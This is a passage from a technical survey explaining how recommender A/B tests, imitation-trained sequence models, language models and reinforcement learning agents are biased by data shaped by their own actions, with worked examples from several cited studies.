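With data diversion, the company still assigns individual users at random, but each recommender learns only from its own users. This stops the leak but leaves each recommender with half the data it would have in normal use. In the example, recommender 1 loses 3 minutes and recommender 0 loses half a minute, because recommender 1's data are more valuable. The problem is worse if the groups are unequal, since a new recommender that learns from 5% of users will look bad next to one that learns from 95%. The company can avoid this by comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else on the old recommender, outside the comparison.

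User-corpus co-diversion divides the items as well as the users, so each group can see only its own half of the catalogue. This prevents the two recommenders from sharing information about any item, but it gives both less to choose from. The table assumes that the full catalogue adds 6 minutes to recommender 1's result and 4 minutes to recommender 0's. Halving the catalogue removes 3 minutes from recommender 1 and 2 from recommender 0, which is enough to make the test favour the wrong recommender again.

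The ranking of the designs in the table reflects the numbers chosen for the example. The ranking was nearly the reverse in Brennan and colleagues' main simulation, which had 100 users and 1,000 items. All three designs reduced the bias of an ordinary test, which in the worst cases exaggerated how often users took up a recommender's suggestions by nearly a factor of ten. Co-diversion reduced the bias the most and clustering the least. However, clustering did not create a new bias in the opposite direction, as the other two designs sometimes did by limiting the data or items available to a recommender.

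A company can also leave the data pooled and change how each recommender learns from it. In one method that Brennan and colleagues describe, a recommender gives less weight to data from its competitor's users if it would have been unlikely to collect that data itself. But the company then has to estimate how likely each recommender was to suggest each item.

### When an ordinary test still picks the better recommender

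A biased test can still lead to the right decision. If, as in the example, both recommenders benefit equally from any given data, this benefit cancels out when the company compares them, because they learn from the same pool. An ordinary test therefore measures only their difference in basic performance, which is 48 − 50, or −2 minutes. The true difference also includes the 5 minutes by which recommender 1's data are better.

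The test picks the wrong recommender only if the one that performs worse at first produces data that is better by enough to outweigh its initial disadvantage. If showing new videos reduced watch time by 6 minutes instead of 2, recommender 1 would reach 50 minutes when everyone used it, compared with 51 for recommender 0. The test would show a difference of −6 minutes when the true difference is −1, which is far too large but has the right sign. If both recommenders explored to the same extent, their data would be equally useful and the test would have no bias, even though they shared all their data.

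An ordinary A/B test is least reliable when a company wants to know whether more exploration is worthwhile, because the harm from exploration lowers only the exploring recommender's results, while the benefit improves the results of both.

The company can look for this problem by varying the size of the groups. If 10% of users have recommender 1, the model gives 49.5 minutes for recommender 1 and 51.5 for recommender 0. If 50% have it, the model gives 51.5 and 53.5. The difference is −2 minutes both times, but recommender 0 improves by 2 minutes although nobody has changed it, which suggests that it is learning from recommender 1's users.

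In this model, each recommender's result changes linearly with the share of users who get recommender 1. Extending the lines gives 54 minutes for recommender 1 at a share of 100% and 51 minutes for recommender 0 at a share of zero, which are the correct values. Real systems may not be linear. Also, if the company expands the test over several weeks, a holiday or a popular new series could raise viewing in both groups. Testing the two group sizes at the same time in different countries would avoid the second problem, but the estimates would be noisier.

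## Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series, such as a word in a text or a move in a game, from the items before it. A developer can turn it into an agent by training it on records of an expert at work and then letting it take whatever action it predicts the expert would take. Each action joins the record from which the model makes its next prediction, so the model changes its own data even if nobody retrains it, and it can treat its own actions as the expert's.

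A sequence model risks self-delusion, the error of treating its own generated actions as evidence about hidden facts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this error with a one-move game.

### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows which box contains the prize and opens that one. A model trains on records of many such games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Of 1,000 records, about 500 are "box 1, prize", the rest are "box 2, prize", and none include the frog.

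The trained model predicts the expert's games perfectly. It gives each box a 50% chance of being the one the expert opens, and once the expert opens box 1, it predicts the prize with certainty. The expert's choice is evidence because it depends on what the expert knows.

Now the model plays in the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. The record is "box 1", as it was in 500 of the expert's games, so the model again predicts the prize with certainty, even though the box contains the frog half the time.

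Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box that the player opens and o what is inside. If the model conditions on its own choice, its belief that the prize is in box 1 becomes

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1 or in box 2. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, the belief stays at ½, and the predicted chance of a prize is

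P(prize | do(a = 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

Once the box is open, the model can also use what was inside. The two ways of updating are then

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The intervention removes the term P(a | θ), the chance that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. The evidence from the outcome stays. As Ortega and colleagues put it, a model can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

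If the box contains the frog, the model that intervenes correctly infers that the prize is in box 2. The model that conditions gave this outcome a probability of zero, so updating by Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero, which leaves its belief undefined.

### Several steps

Ortega and colleagues use a five-armed bandit to test whether a model corrects itself when it gets more attempts. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. The model is given all these probabilities, but not which arm is best.

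Suppose the model starts by pulling arm 3 and wins nothing. An expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best arm as if some other arm were. A failure is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best. A model that conditions on its own pull combines the two, so the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, double. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, it updates only on the failure, and the odds fall to a third of their earlier value.

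| Pulls of arm 3, all failures | Belief that arm 3 is best, conditioning | Belief that arm 3 is best, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method, in which arm 1 is the best. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs with conditioning, and in one of those two it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds. With intervention, it was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of every run.

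Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call this repetition "latching". They varied how often the expert errs and how often the feedback on a pull is wrong. They found a sharp boundary between settings where a model that conditions on its own pulls ends up performing as well as the expert and settings where it can repeat its first random choice for 2,000 rounds.

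The boundary follows from the same updating rules. Let p be the expert's chance of picking the best arm, q the chance of picking any particular other arm, and ε the share of feedback that is wrong. A model that is already convinced of a wrong arm tends to stay convinced if

(p − q) · ln(p/q) > (p + q) · (1 − 2ε) · ln((1 − ε)/ε)

The left side is the average evidence per round that the model draws from its own pulls, and the right side is the average it draws from the feedback. With five arms and an expert who is right 60% of the time, the model stays stuck if more than about 14% of the feedback is wrong. With an expert who is right 90% of the time, that threshold falls below 3%. A better expert makes the problem worse because the model gives more weight to each of its own pulls. Swamy and colleagues also found that conditioning worked over a wider range of conditions when the expert made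 more mistakes.

### Thompson sampling and the order of causes

Treating past actions as interventions turns imitation into the bandit rule known as Thompson sampling. The model's chance of choosing action a next is

Σ P(a | θ) · P(θ | do(past actions), past outcomes)

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. A program can sample from this by drawing one value of θ from the posterior distribution and doing what the expert would do if that value were true. While the posterior is still spread out, the draws differ and the model tries different arms. As outcomes accumulate, the draws concentrate on the truth, and under broad conditions the model's behaviour converges to the expert's. A model that conditions on its own actions also draws from a posterior, but one that narrows before the outcomes justify it.

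Dropping P(a | θ) is correct only if θ was settled before the action. Suppose the expert instead picks a box first, and a host then puts the prize inside it. The records would look the same, with 500 games of "box 1, prize" and 500 of "box 2, prize". But in this game, a model that picks box 1 at random will find the prize there, so it is right to be certain. The designer can't tell from the records which of the two games produced them, and has to know the order of causes from another source.

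The problem disappears if the model sees everything that guided the expert's choice. If a label shows where the prize is, the model's own choice adds no information about the location, so conditioning on the choice and intervening on it give the same answer. The same condition allowed an analyst to trust the log of a program that records all of its inputs. Nearly meeting this condition is often enough. If a driving model sees the red light for which the driver braked, the braking adds little information. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in many areas where observations are this informative.

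### Training on the model's own games

A large sequence model doesn't contain separate formulas for P(a | θ) and P(o | θ, a), so nobody can delete one of them. Ortega and colleagues instead propose training the model to behave correctly, using two kinds of signal.

The model learns to predict observations through ordinary training, called factual teaching. It predicts what is in the box, sees what is there, and receives a penalty of −log of the probability it gave to that outcome. For actions, the model learns through counterfactual teaching. It gives a probability to each action the expert might take, then draws its own action, which goes into the record. The expert, who can see θ, then reveals the action it would have taken. The penalty is −log of the probability the model gave to the expert's action. The trainer then discards the expert's action, and the game continues from the model's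 action.

In 1,000 training games, the model opens box 1 about 500 times and finds the prize there about 250 times, so it learns to expect the prize half the time. If the rules allow a second attempt, the expert always answers box 2 after a frog in box 1, and the model learns this too. Because the model chose without knowing θ, the frequencies in these games match those under intervention, and ordinary fitting learns them. Ortega and colleagues prove this for games of any finite length, provided the model is flexible enough to represent the solution.

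Recordings of an expert can't replace these games. If the model's first action differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a game with a different θ. Collecting more recordings doesn't solve this, and Ortega and colleagues left the problem open. Conversation is harder still, because either the user or the model may have written any given word, and the word's implications depend on which of them wrote it. A sequence of three yes-or-no symbols has 8 possible histories, but 64 if each symbol may come from either source.

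Swamy and colleagues prove a more general result about learning from one's own interaction. If the history eventually reveals what the expert knew and the learner can recover from early mistakes, a learner trained on its own attempts can match the expert's average performance over a long episode, because its early errors stop mattering. For a learner trained only on recordings of the expert, the guarantee depends on the sum of all its errors, including the early ones.

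They also tested this on simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The expert saw the target, while in one task the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving the learner its last five time steps should have helped it work out the target, but it worsened the performance of a learner trained to copy recordings of the expert. It did not harm a learner trained with DAgger, in which the expert labels the situations that the learner gets itself into.

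### The same failure without an expert to ask

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert available throughout training. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that retraining the model on its own games and their results can remove self-delusion without an expert. For this to work, the hidden fact must be redrawn for each game, and the record must match what really happened.

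The test was a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had a new random setting each time. The model trained on games played by experts who knew the whole code, so it learned that when a player has flipped the last switches, the lock opens. A measure of how far its predictions of success were from the true chances fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after retraining on its own attempts. The share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the retraining corrected the model's expectations much more than its play. A model trained only on random attempts opened 0.05% of the locks.

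Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a language model's own text to its training data would only confirm its delusions, which seems to contradict this. But the two kinds of data differ, because the record of a padlock game includes whether the lock opened, while a generated sentence usually comes with no test of whether it is true.

Keeping the old data also affects what the model learns. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 of the model's prize-or-frog games to 1,000 of the expert's without marking who played. Box 1 contains the prize in all 500 of the expert's games that start with it and in 250 of the model's 500. For games that start with box 1, the retrained model will give the prize a probability of 75%, although the correct figure is 100% when the expert plays and 50% when the model does.

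### Predictor-policy incoherence

Douglas and colleagues describe a second failure, which makes agents too cautious instead of too confident. It affects models when a developer asks them for actions by specifying success, as in "what comes next in a game that the player won?" The hidden fact here is the player's skill.

In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time whatever follows. Any other sequence loses. The model trains on players who choose at random. Of those who start with a diamond, a quarter go on to win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. Among winners, the share who started with a diamond is therefore

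(½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓

When asked to play like a winner, the model starts with a diamond only a third of the time. But if it starts with a diamond, it always wins, because every winner who started that way played two more diamonds, and the model will do the same. Its choice of first move makes sense only for a player who expects to play the rest of the game badly. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence.

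Retraining on the model's own winning games also corrects this error. From then on, a diamond start wins every time and a heart start half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond. Over four rounds, its share rises from 33% to 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%, and the chance of winning rises from 67% to 94%. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to the best possible play in any game with finitely many steps, states and actions, provided the first model gives every action some chance.

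Their experiment with noughts and crosses supports only part of the theory. They trained a model on all 255,168 possible games, asked it to win against a random opponent, and retrained it twice on its own games. Its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83, with a draw counting as half. The measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The theorem is only about a long-run decline, so these two rounds of retraining neither contradict nor confirm it.

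### Errors in a language model's own context

Douglas and colleagues suggest how self-delusion could arise in a language model. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper may guess "Maxwell" when asked. The people who wrote its training text usually had a reason for naming an author, so the model continues as if it were established that Maxwell wrote the paper.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurement of how a model's past output affects it. The researchers gave models a list that assigned a number to each of many five-letter words. In every turn, the user named a word and the model added the word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the main group, Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half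 of its runs.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy still fell steadily as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but they too got worse when some were wrong.

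This differs slightly from the prize-or-frog problem. The list and the words are all in view, so no hidden fact determines the right answer, and the delusion should vanish by Ortega and colleagues' condition. But the writer's reliability is still hidden. Suppose that half of the writers in a model's training text make mistakes in 2% of their sums and the other half in 50%. After a single mistake, the chance that the writer is careless is 0.5/0.52, or 96%, and the best forecast is a 48% chance of error in the next sum. A model that continues the text to match this forecast will make errors it could have avoided. This is closer to predictor-policy incoherence, where the model also acts on a guess about who is playing. Sinha and colleagues offer a similar explanation when they compare self-conditioning to the way models learn from examples in a prompt.

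Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because an agent can repeat a mistake for many reasons.

### Length, copying and commitment

A long context can impair a model's performance regardless of its content. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) lists studies in which irrelevant sentences, or even blank space, lowered accuracy, and *Reasoning Shift* (2026) finds that extra context makes models check their work less often. Length probably explains part of the decline over 100 turns, but it can't explain the difference between clean and faulty histories, which had the same number of turns.

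Copying is a more serious alternative explanation. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six small language models that could call software tools. After a call failed and the error message appeared in the context, the probability that the models would repeat that call, rather than choose one of three others, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained, which he attributes to the models copying text they have just seen.

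That percentage alone doesn't rule out self-delusion. With a neutral reply, the only evidence is the action itself, the term P(a | θ), and a model that mistook its own call for an expert's would also favour that call. Better evidence comes from the remedy, which replaced the failed call with a description of what had gone wrong. This removed 76% of the effect, even though the description still told the model what had failed. The result suggests that the call's exact wording matters more than anything the model infers from it, at least in models of this size. Deleting the failure made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model then faced the same context that had produced the bad call.

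Failed attempts seem to affect larger agents too. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) assumes that an agent has a higher error rate per step on a retry if the failed attempt is still in its context. Gumaan reports that fitting this model to a set of software tasks gives a rate 7.1 times as high. But agents retry only the tasks they failed, which are harder on average, so the ratio may overstate the harm done by keeping the failed attempt in the context.

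If a model failed to distinguish its own actions from other people's, it should react to both in the same way. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then let them reconsider, sometimes with advice from another model. The researchers either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see it and 33% when it couldn't. With no advice, seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence to about 21 percentage points above the correct level, although the answer contained no new information.

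When the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model, the effect disappeared. The model changed the answer 33% of the time when it was visible and 31% when it was hidden. Plain copying doesn't explain this result, or why the model changed 75% of the wrong answers that researchers had attributed to it in a further test with easy questions. But the result doesn't fit the simplest version of Ortega and colleagues' account either, because the model gave its own answer more weight than another model's, when it should have given its own answer none. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, draws a related conclusion about the confidence that models state in words.

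### Whether reasoning models escape

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history with no errors. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not have this effect, nor did telling models to check their earlier work. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on older ones.

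The researchers give two possible reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may weaken the model's habit of continuing a text in its existing style. Second, the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Its written reasoning did not refer back to its old answers. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) provides some evidence that fresh reasoning matters. In its multi-turn chat tasks, whether Qwen3-8B generated new reasoning in each turn had a large effect, and whether it could still see its old reasoning had a smaller one. Both reasons are compatible with the theory, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own actions and their results, and a model that recalculates the answer from the facts in view does not need to treat its earlier answers as evidence.

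Kumaran and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also stuck to answers it could see, though they tested it on only 150 questions per condition. Errors can also persist within a single stretch of reasoning, where nothing is deleted. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined 484 wrong answers to mathematics problems by four models and classified 89% as cases in which the model made an early mistake and never recovered from it. Because the sample contains only wrong answers, it leaves out most cases in which a model noticed an early mistake and recovered, so the 89% is not the share of early mistakes that lead to wrong answers.

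Agents often do recover from their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) followed agents through tasks with several errors and found that they corrected 57% of later errors by themselves. They corrected 76% of later errors that were the same type as an earlier one and 48% of those that were a different type. One possible reason for the gap is that some types of error are easier to fix every time. Another is that an agent's record of a mistake usually includes what the mistake led to, such as an error message or a failed test, and sometimes a successful repair. The histories in the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, contained wrong totals and nothing to show that they were wrong.

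## Reinforcement learning agents that see only what their policy shows them

A reinforcement learning agent trains on its own actions and their results, so it avoids the self-delusion that comes from misreading an expert's record. But its policy still determines what it sees. As the agent improves, it repeats the same few routes, and its data starts to contain correlations that need not hold elsewhere. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits* and show that it can make an agent fail a few steps away from its usual route.

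### A maze with a signal

The main example is a small maze, the Frozen T-Maze. At the left end, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It then has to walk to the right and step onto the goal of the same colour, which earns 1 point. It loses 1 point for stepping onto the wrong goal and 0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its own position, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it.

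Early in training, the agent moves around at random and reaches every part of the maze after both signals. Later it finds the shortest routes. After a green signal it goes up at once and follows the upper path, and after a purple signal it goes down and follows the lower one. Suppose that both signals are equally common and that an exploring agent takes each path half the time. Then 1,000 runs look like this:

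| Signal | Path | Runs while exploring | Runs under the best policy | Goal that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Upper | 250 | 500 | Green |
| Green | Lower | 250 | 0 | Green |
| Purple | Upper | 250 | 0 | Purple |
| Purple | Lower | 250 | 500 | Purple |

Under the best policy, the rule "on the upper path, head for the green goal" is always right. A neural network that forgets the signal and acts on position alone loses no reward, so training no longer favors remembering the signal. In the test version of the maze, a patch of ice in the middle makes the agent slip from one path to the other. An agent that relies on position then walks to the wrong goal.

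Like Cheryl's potassium deficiency, the signal is a common cause. It affects both the agent's position and which goal gives a reward. But in this case the agent's own policy created the link between the signal and the position, and removed the overlap needed to tell the two apart.

The formal definition uses a state representation Φ(s), which is the part of the available information that the agent uses in state s. A policy π confounds this representation if, for some state and some action a,

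R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy visits. The right side covers every state that has the same representation, including those the policy never visits. In the maze, reaching the green goal always earns 1 point under the best policy. If someone placed the agent there regardless of the signal, it would gain 1 point half the time and lose 1 point half the time.

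### Old data and random moves

Suau and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, in this maze and in two similar grid worlds. PPO updates its policy only on data from the current version of that policy. DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that includes runs by earlier, less skilled versions. PPO's score in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agent settled on its routes. DQN kept playing optimally with and without ice, but it needed the older data to do so. When the buffer held only the last 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000, its score on the ice also fell.

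Random moves also helped agents cope with the ice. DQN managed despite the small buffer if it kept choosing 10% of its actions at random, and PPO managed if random moves replaced 20% of its actions. But random moves weren't enough in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent must pick up a key at one end and open a door at the other.

*Breaking Habits*, a follow-up by Suau (2025), reports numbers that may explain why. In this version, training starts close to the key. The table shows how often the agent has the key when it reaches the last cell before the door.

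| Chance of taking the best action | Has the key at the door |
|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% |
| 60% | 93.1% |
| 70% | 98.2% |
| 80% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

The agent can only move left or right, so the first row describes purely random movement. Even then, the agent has the key on five out of six visits to the door. An agent that errs one time in ten reaches the door without the key at most about once in 1,000 visits. Overlap holds in principle, but the agent has almost no data from which to learn that the key matters.

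Suau's partial remedy is to reinforce each action in proportion to its advantage rather than its Q-value. The Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect after taking the action, and the advantage is the Q-value minus the average value of the agent's situation. Suppose an agent judges its situation by position alone and takes the best action 90% of the time. Opening the door with the key has a Q-value of 1 but an advantage of only 0.006, because the average value at the door is already 0.994. Trying the door without the key has an advantage of −0.994. A rare failure therefore changes the policy far more than a routine success does.

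In all three grid worlds, PPO agents trained on advantages coped with the altered test versions, while those trained on Q-values did badly. But most PPO software rescales the advantages in each batch of data, which removes the effect. Suau suspects this is why PPO failed in the earlier study. Suau also acknowledges that advantages don't guarantee that an agent will learn the true causes. They can't help if the informative failures never happen.

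The researchers designed these grid worlds to expose policy confounding, so the results don't show how common it is in realistic tasks. For agents that store records of their past work, *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) proposes a procedure for finding spurious correlations in those records.

### The bear in the forest

An agent whose policy uses all the right information can still wrongly predict the effects of its actions when it plans. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues examine agents that plan with a partial model in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A partial model predicts the results of a series of actions without predicting everything the agent will see along the way. Such models are popular because predicting whole images is slow and difficult.

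In the paper's example, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest. In the forest it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability, and can hug the bear or run away. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives -0.5, and running away gives 0. Even an agent that always makes the right choice in the forest averages only 0.5 there, so it should stay at home.

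Suppose the agent has visited the forest 1,000 times and made the right choice in 90% of cases:

| | Teddy bear | Grizzly bear | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugged | 450 | 50 | 0.85 |
| Ran away | 50 | 450 | 0 |

A partial model that predicts reward from the actions alone learns that going to the forest and hugging is worth 0.85. This is an accurate summary of the past, but it is the wrong number for planning:

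Observed: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85

Under do(hug): 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25

An agent that plans with the first number leaves home for the forest. The error grows as the agent's past behaviour improves. If the agent had never hugged a grizzly, the model would predict a reward of 1 for hugging.

The agent saw the bear every time and based its action on what it saw, but the model lacked that information. Rezende and colleagues mention a similar medical case, in which a model learns that leaving hospital makes people more likely to be healthy.

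One solution is to make the model predict everything the policy reacts to, but this gives up the speed of a partial model. Rezende and colleagues instead add a variable that lies between what the agent sees and what it does. The simplest choice is the intended action, which the agent usually takes but occasionally replaces with a random one. The bear affects the final action only through the intention, so once the model has the intention, the action gives no further information about the bear.

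If the agent's intentions are right 90% of the time, the model learns these averages:

| Intended action | Actual action | Chance of a teddy bear | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | Hug | 90% | 0.85 |
| Hug | Run | 90% | 0 |
| Run | Hug | 10% | −0.35 |
| Run | Run | 10% | 0 |

The agent has each intention half the time, so hugging every bear is worth ½ × 0.85 + ½ × (−0.35) = 0.25, the correct value. The best plan in the forest is to follow its intention, which is worth 0.425, so the agent stays at home. The third row, which corrects the error, contains data only because the agent sometimes acts against its intention.

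Rezende and colleagues tested the repair in a simulation where the agent's past choices in the forest were also right 90% of the time. With the ordinary partial model, the agent predicted a reward of more than 0.6 but received less, while with the corrected model it received 0.6, as predicted. The repair also worked in a three-dimensional maze with food placed randomly on the left or right, where the corrected model correctly predicted food about half the time. MuZero, a planning program from DeepMind, was affected less by the problem than expected, partly because its estimate of the value of the first action is correct even when its later predictions are wrong.

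The corrected model can be used to evaluate only those plans that depend on the starting situation, the actions and the recorded intentions. In the example, it can't be used to find the plan worth 0.5, because that plan requires reacting to the bear itself. The correction also covers only changes in the agent's policy, and other changes in the environment can expose similar errors. In *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025), an agent's learned model treated a variable that was only correlated with the reward as a cause of it, and the agent failed badly when the researchers changed the conditions.

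### Two agents, one stream of data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that, despite these problems, an agent usually does much worse when it learns from another agent's experience instead of its own. They borrowed their design from a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled the movements producing it learned to see properly.

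In the machine version, two copies of a DQN agent start with different random weights. The active agent plays a game, and both agents train on the same batches of its experience in the same order. The passive agent plays only in tests, and it does not learn from them. The researchers ran this tandem experiment on 57 Atari games, with 200 million steps of play per game.

The active agent succeeded, so its data are good enough for a network of this design to learn from. Yet the passive agent generally performed far worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the situations in the data. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent also increasingly overestimated the value of some actions.

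Suppose going left in some situation earns a reward of 10 and going right earns 4. Once the active agent has learned this, it goes left except in the 1% of visits when it picks at random. A thousand visits then provide 995 examples of going left and five of going right. Five examples would be enough for a program that stored each value separately, but a neural network adjusts many estimates at once, and fitting the 995 examples may push its estimate for going right up to 12. If this happens to the active agent, it starts going right, repeatedly gets 4, and corrects the estimate. If it happens to the passive agent, the agent still receives mostly examples of going left, and its mistake appears only when it has to play.

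In a second version of the experiment, one agent was trained normally, then frozen and copied. The frozen agent kept playing while the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy began identical to the frozen agent and already played well, but its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. So the learner needs data that keep changing in response to its current errors, and data from its own earlier policy are not enough.

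Ostrovski and colleagues tested other explanations. DQN uses bootstrapping: it trains each value estimate partly on its own estimate for the next situation, so errors can spread. When the passive agent used the active agent's estimates instead, it stopped overestimating, but the gap in performance narrowed only a little. The copy in the second experiment also collapsed when it trained without bootstrapping, on the rewards that had followed. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse.

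Giving the passive agent some experience of its own worked much better. Most of the gap closed when 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own play, and the gap disappeared at 50%. More random moves by the active agent also helped, because they produced more examples of the actions it normally avoids.

### When acting on an error corrects it

Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this benefit corrective feedback. In a bandit problem, for example, an agent that overestimates an option picks it, gets a lower reward than it expected and lowers its estimate. Underestimates can persist, as in the bandit experiments, unless the agent explores.

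Corrective feedback can fail when rewards come several steps after an action. Suppose a door leads to a room that is worth nothing, but the agent estimates the room's value at 10. With bootstrapping, each time the agent opens the door, it moves its estimate of the door's value towards its estimate of the room's value. Opening the door repeatedly only reinforces the error until the agent corrects its estimate of the room.

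An agent that often enters the room will usually correct that estimate, but the situations at the end of a long series of choices tend to be the rarest in its data. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states, with rewards at the four end points. Every run passes through the first state, but if the agent chooses at random, only a quarter of the runs reach any given end point. If the agent uses a neural network, training on the first state can also change the estimates for the end points and undo earlier corrections.

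They prove that for some trees of depth H, the number of updates needed grows at least in proportion to (1/γ)^H, where γ < 1 is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, ten more levels nearly triple this minimum. The result holds even if the agent can train on every possible transition, so the problem comes from how much weight the agent gives each experience, not from a lack of exploration.

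Their remedy gives less weight to experiences whose training targets are probably wrong. On a benchmark of ten robot tasks and several single tasks, it reached a final success rate 50% higher than a standard algorithm did. *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (Robohub, 2020), the researchers' summary for a wider audience, adds that in earlier work, this type of learning seemed to work best with data spread evenly over all states and actions. This is compatible with the tandem experiments, because an agent's own data can be better than another agent's and still be worse than evenly spread data, which an agent can seldom obtain in practice.

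### Agents that train in a learned simulator

Some agents learn a simulator of their environment, called a world model, and train their policy inside it. The world model learns from observed outcomes, without bootstrapping, so one might expect it to learn equally well from data collected by any agent. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, using DreamerV3, a leading agent of this type, on 31 robot-control and game tasks.

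The agents that learned from another agent's data again tended to do worse. A policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, such as a shortcut that doesn't exist. An active agent tries the shortcut, finds that it doesn't work, and gets the data needed to correct the simulator. A passive agent never finds out, because it learns only from data that another agent collected. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. Its training data covered the typical place on its final route 650 times. A passive agent that received the same batches in the same order had data covering the typical place on its own final route 37 times.

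The disadvantage didn't appear in every task. In some tasks, agents that had the active agent's complete data from the start learned faster at first, and in a simplified Space Invaders they needed no data of their own. Elsewhere, adding about 10% self-generated data generally restored the active agent's level of performance. A version that collected its own data only when its simulator was doing badly needed an average of 5.67%. That figure understates the interaction required, because the agent also played four test episodes every 5,000 steps to decide whether it needed more data.

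Chen and colleagues also found that training only on the second half of the active agent's data, when the agent was already skilled, gave worse results than training on all of it. Data from an agent rewarded for exploring helped. But in hard tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run, pure exploration produced too much irrelevant experience, and a mixture of exploration and ordinary reward worked better.

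The danger of training on expert data fits the results from the Frozen T-Maze, where the best policy also produced the narrowest data. In both cases, an agent fails in situations where it has little training data. The passive agent's own choices lead it to places the active agent rarely visited, while the maze agent does well until the ice pushes it off its usual path. Training on its own data corrects an agent's errors along the routes it currently takes, but can leave errors elsewhere uncorrected.

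### What one policy's data can establish

If an agent records everything its policy reacts to, it can use its own data to estimate the immediate effect of each action in the situations it visits, provided it sometimes takes each action in those situations. But even a policy with some randomness may rarely lead to certain situations, such as being at the door without the key.

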